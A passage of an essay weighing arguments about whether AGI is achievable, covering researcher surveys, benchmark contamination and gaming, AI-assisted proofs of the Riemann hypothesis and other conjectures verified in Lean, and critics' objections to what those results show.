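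Forecasters like to predict things they can count, such as benchmark scores and revenue, and AI has done especially well on those. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

All these forecasts are about how soon something will happen, so a person who thinks AGI is impossible in practice could have predicted every number in the table correctly. But the experts' recent misses do weaken one common reason for believing AGI is impossible, which is that experts look at a task and judge it to be hopelessly far off.

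### What researchers doubt

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Ticong (2025) covered the survey for eWeek in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, under a headline stating that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an unrealistic goal. The headline left out the qualification about current approaches, though the article included it.

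The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, so the result doesn't measure how many researchers think AGI is impossible in practice. Schmidhuber could have answered with the 76%, since he thinks that scaling language models has little to do with AGI, but he still expects AGI. It's also unclear how the result applies to the systems of late 2026. Developers have since added a lot of trial-and-error training and let models work for hours as agents, and the respondents might or might not call that scaling up a current approach.

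The December 2024 survey is weak evidence about the stronger claim. If the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem by about 2054, at least half expected this within about thirty years. Their skepticism was about the date, and the forecast covered only one part of what AGI would have to do.

### Arguments about motives

Each camp also tries to explain why the other believes what it does. Van Rooij and colleagues list "AI-as-marketing" among the meanings of the term AI, because the label helps to sell technology and attract funding, and they complain that big technology companies dominate the discussion. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, accuses skeptics of a "shell game". He says they promise to change their minds when AI does some particular thing, and then, when AI does it, say that nobody ever doubted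 it would. He thinks you now have to be "a particular kind of idiot" to deny what has happened.

Some of these suspicions are reasonable. A company that needs investors has an interest in telling them that AGI is near. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, but once a claim has been checked, the company's motives have little bearing on whether it is correct. In November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), many people doubted the proof partly because of the date. Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible and denied a commercial motive. A day later, outside mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer.

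The same goes for skeptics. Landgrebe founded an AI company, but arguing against his own interests does not make his argument any better.

### What is wrong with the benchmarks

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the test scores AI companies publish don't measure what people think they measure, which is a better objection than the one about hype. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, became a standard measure of progress, and the best reported scores were near 80%.

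In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected solutions that worked. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and answers had been public for years.

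These two defects push scores in opposite directions, since a model scores too high if it has seen the answers and too low if the tests reject correct work. The 59.4% applies only to the problems the model had trouble with, where you would expect to find broken tests, and comes to about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith treat the audit as evidence that the benchmark overstated what models could do, but the flawed tests are evidence that it also understated their abilities.

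Leaked answers are a problem outside programming too. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which models could guess incorrect options that had been hidden from them in multiple-choice tests, which is hard to do without having seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no generally reliable way to detect such leaks. On SWE-bench Pro, whose private portion came from code that wasn't public, leading models at first scored about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the scores were low partly because the tasks were longer and harder.

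They also describe how companies could improve their position on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. With enough versions, one will look good by luck. Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that none of this proves their thesis. They write that it "would of course be a mistake" to think so, because their thesis is that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and the audits show only that particular tests are faulty. They also concede that models keep improving on tests with better protection against leaks.

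But they do predict that tests with hidden, constantly renewed material from non-ergodic processes will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. This prediction is worth taking seriously because we can look for such tests and see how machines do.

### Results that leaked answers cannot explain

Unsolved problems are one such test, because they have no known answers that could leak. On October 6, 2026, three days before the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science. The most famous result came in November.

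The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime. The hypothesis is that the true number of primes up to *n* differs from the number you'd expect by not much more than √*n*. Up to a million, for example, the expected number is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below √*n*, which is 1,000. Mathematicians had checked enormous numbers of cases, but a proof has to cover all of them.

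Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that over the next day, dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar-looking statement. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, then accepted the raw proof.

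This proof was not in the training data. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician, had been sharing a 940-page draft with colleagues for months, but his argument is different, and readers found problems in it within hours of its publication. Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that AI might help produce one in 2050. Claude's own forecast was also poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows it giving a 0.05% chance of success within forty days and warning that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated".

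The results OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even an approximate answer slightly better than the one a standard method gives. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She complained that OpenAI's paper was horribly written, but said the proof introduces a completely new kind of code, which she called "alien craziness". This proof also has a Lean certificate, although hardly anyone seemed to understand the proof when it came out. If Moshkovitz is right about the code, the machine did more than recombine methods that experts already had.

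### How much of this did the machine do?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says current AI could not have achieved it alone. Alpöge's account partly supports Marcus. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and found the right place to try it, but Claude then supplied decisive steps and, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise says this result seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

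*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes this result from other recent ones, citing a report that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Marcus's point therefore applies well to the Riemann hypothesis but poorly to AI mathematics in general. He also argues that a real AGI wouldn't have needed Alpöge. That standard seems too strict, since many generally intelligent people had worked on the problem over 167 years without solving it alone.

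De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the machine hasn't yet produced a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. Written out in words, this one would fill more than 250,000 pages. But they are objecting to its value as mathematics, and the machine still had to find an argument that no person had found. They do have a point about AGI, because explaining an idea is also cognitive work that mathematicians do every day, and Claude and Alpöge haven't yet done it for this proof.

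### Questions about the future

Forecasting contests test Landgrebe and Smith's prediction better than mathematics does, because mathematics is an unusually tidy subject. Contestants answer questions about events such as elections, price changes and wars before anyone knows the outcomes, and the organizers keep writing new questions. The events come from the kind of complex system that supposedly cannot be modeled mathematically.

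The forecasting website Metaculus compares the forecasts of people and AI systems. Such comparisons need many questions, because even good forecasters are sometimes badly wrong. A single bad forecast, such as Claude's about the Riemann hypothesis, is weak evidence of poor forecasting ability.

This is close to the test Landgrebe and Smith asked for, and a machine that kept up with the best people over many questions would count against their prediction. They could consistently answer that forecasting needs only a partial model of society, since they allow that partial models exist, but people get by with partial models too. The contests do leave out a lot. Each question has a clear answer and a closing date, and a forecaster only has to state a probability, while someone who runs a school or settles a family quarrel has to decide what to do and then deal with how everyone reacts.

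### What these results leave standing

The intractability theorem still stands after this year's results. It states that no fast method can learn every distribution, and proving theorems doesn't contradict that. Some of the new results slightly support its assumptions, which are P ≠ NP and a bit more. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication, which researchers have long seen as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy's objection that the theorem uses no fact about people also still stands, because it never depended on P and NP being equal.

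The results also don't refute the claim that existing systems are "decoys". Van Rooij and colleagues expect such systems to look impressive in some situations and fail in others, and a proof about prime numbers can't show what Claude would do in those other situations. The results do count against the cruder view that a language model can only reproduce what people have already written.

Marcus's strongest point is that success in mathematics may not extend to other fields. A machine can use Lean to check whether a proof is right, and Lean's library, Mathlib, contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the Riemann result with Deep Blue, which changed very little outside chess. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software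 and hold conversations. But he may be right that AI will improve more slowly where answers are hard to check. Williams suggests that we might end up with machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

None of these results required a body, and success in number theory doesn't show whether a robot could nurse a patient or repair an old roof. Landgrebe and Smith think a robot never could, because such practical skill works below the level of awareness and so no suitable training data could exist. That doesn't follow, because a robot can record what happens when it tries something, as Schmidhuber's humanoid did at its table, without having to put its skill into words. But builders lack evidence that this works outside a few narrow tasks.

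The results also provide little evidence about machines that choose their own goals. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question by showing that a larger share of the relevant numbers obey the hypothesis than anyone had proved before. It got a useful result from an assignment it could not complete, but a person had chosen the assignment.

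This challenges Jaeger's doubt that a machine with no needs of its own can tell what is relevant, since finding such a proof means picking a few useful ideas out of an enormous number of useless ones. It also gives Schmidhuber little support, because the machines didn't choose their own problems. Better evidence for him would be a new question, generated by a machine, that mathematicians then found worth years of work. Lenat's AM came fairly close in the 1970s, but Ramanujan had already studied the question it produced.
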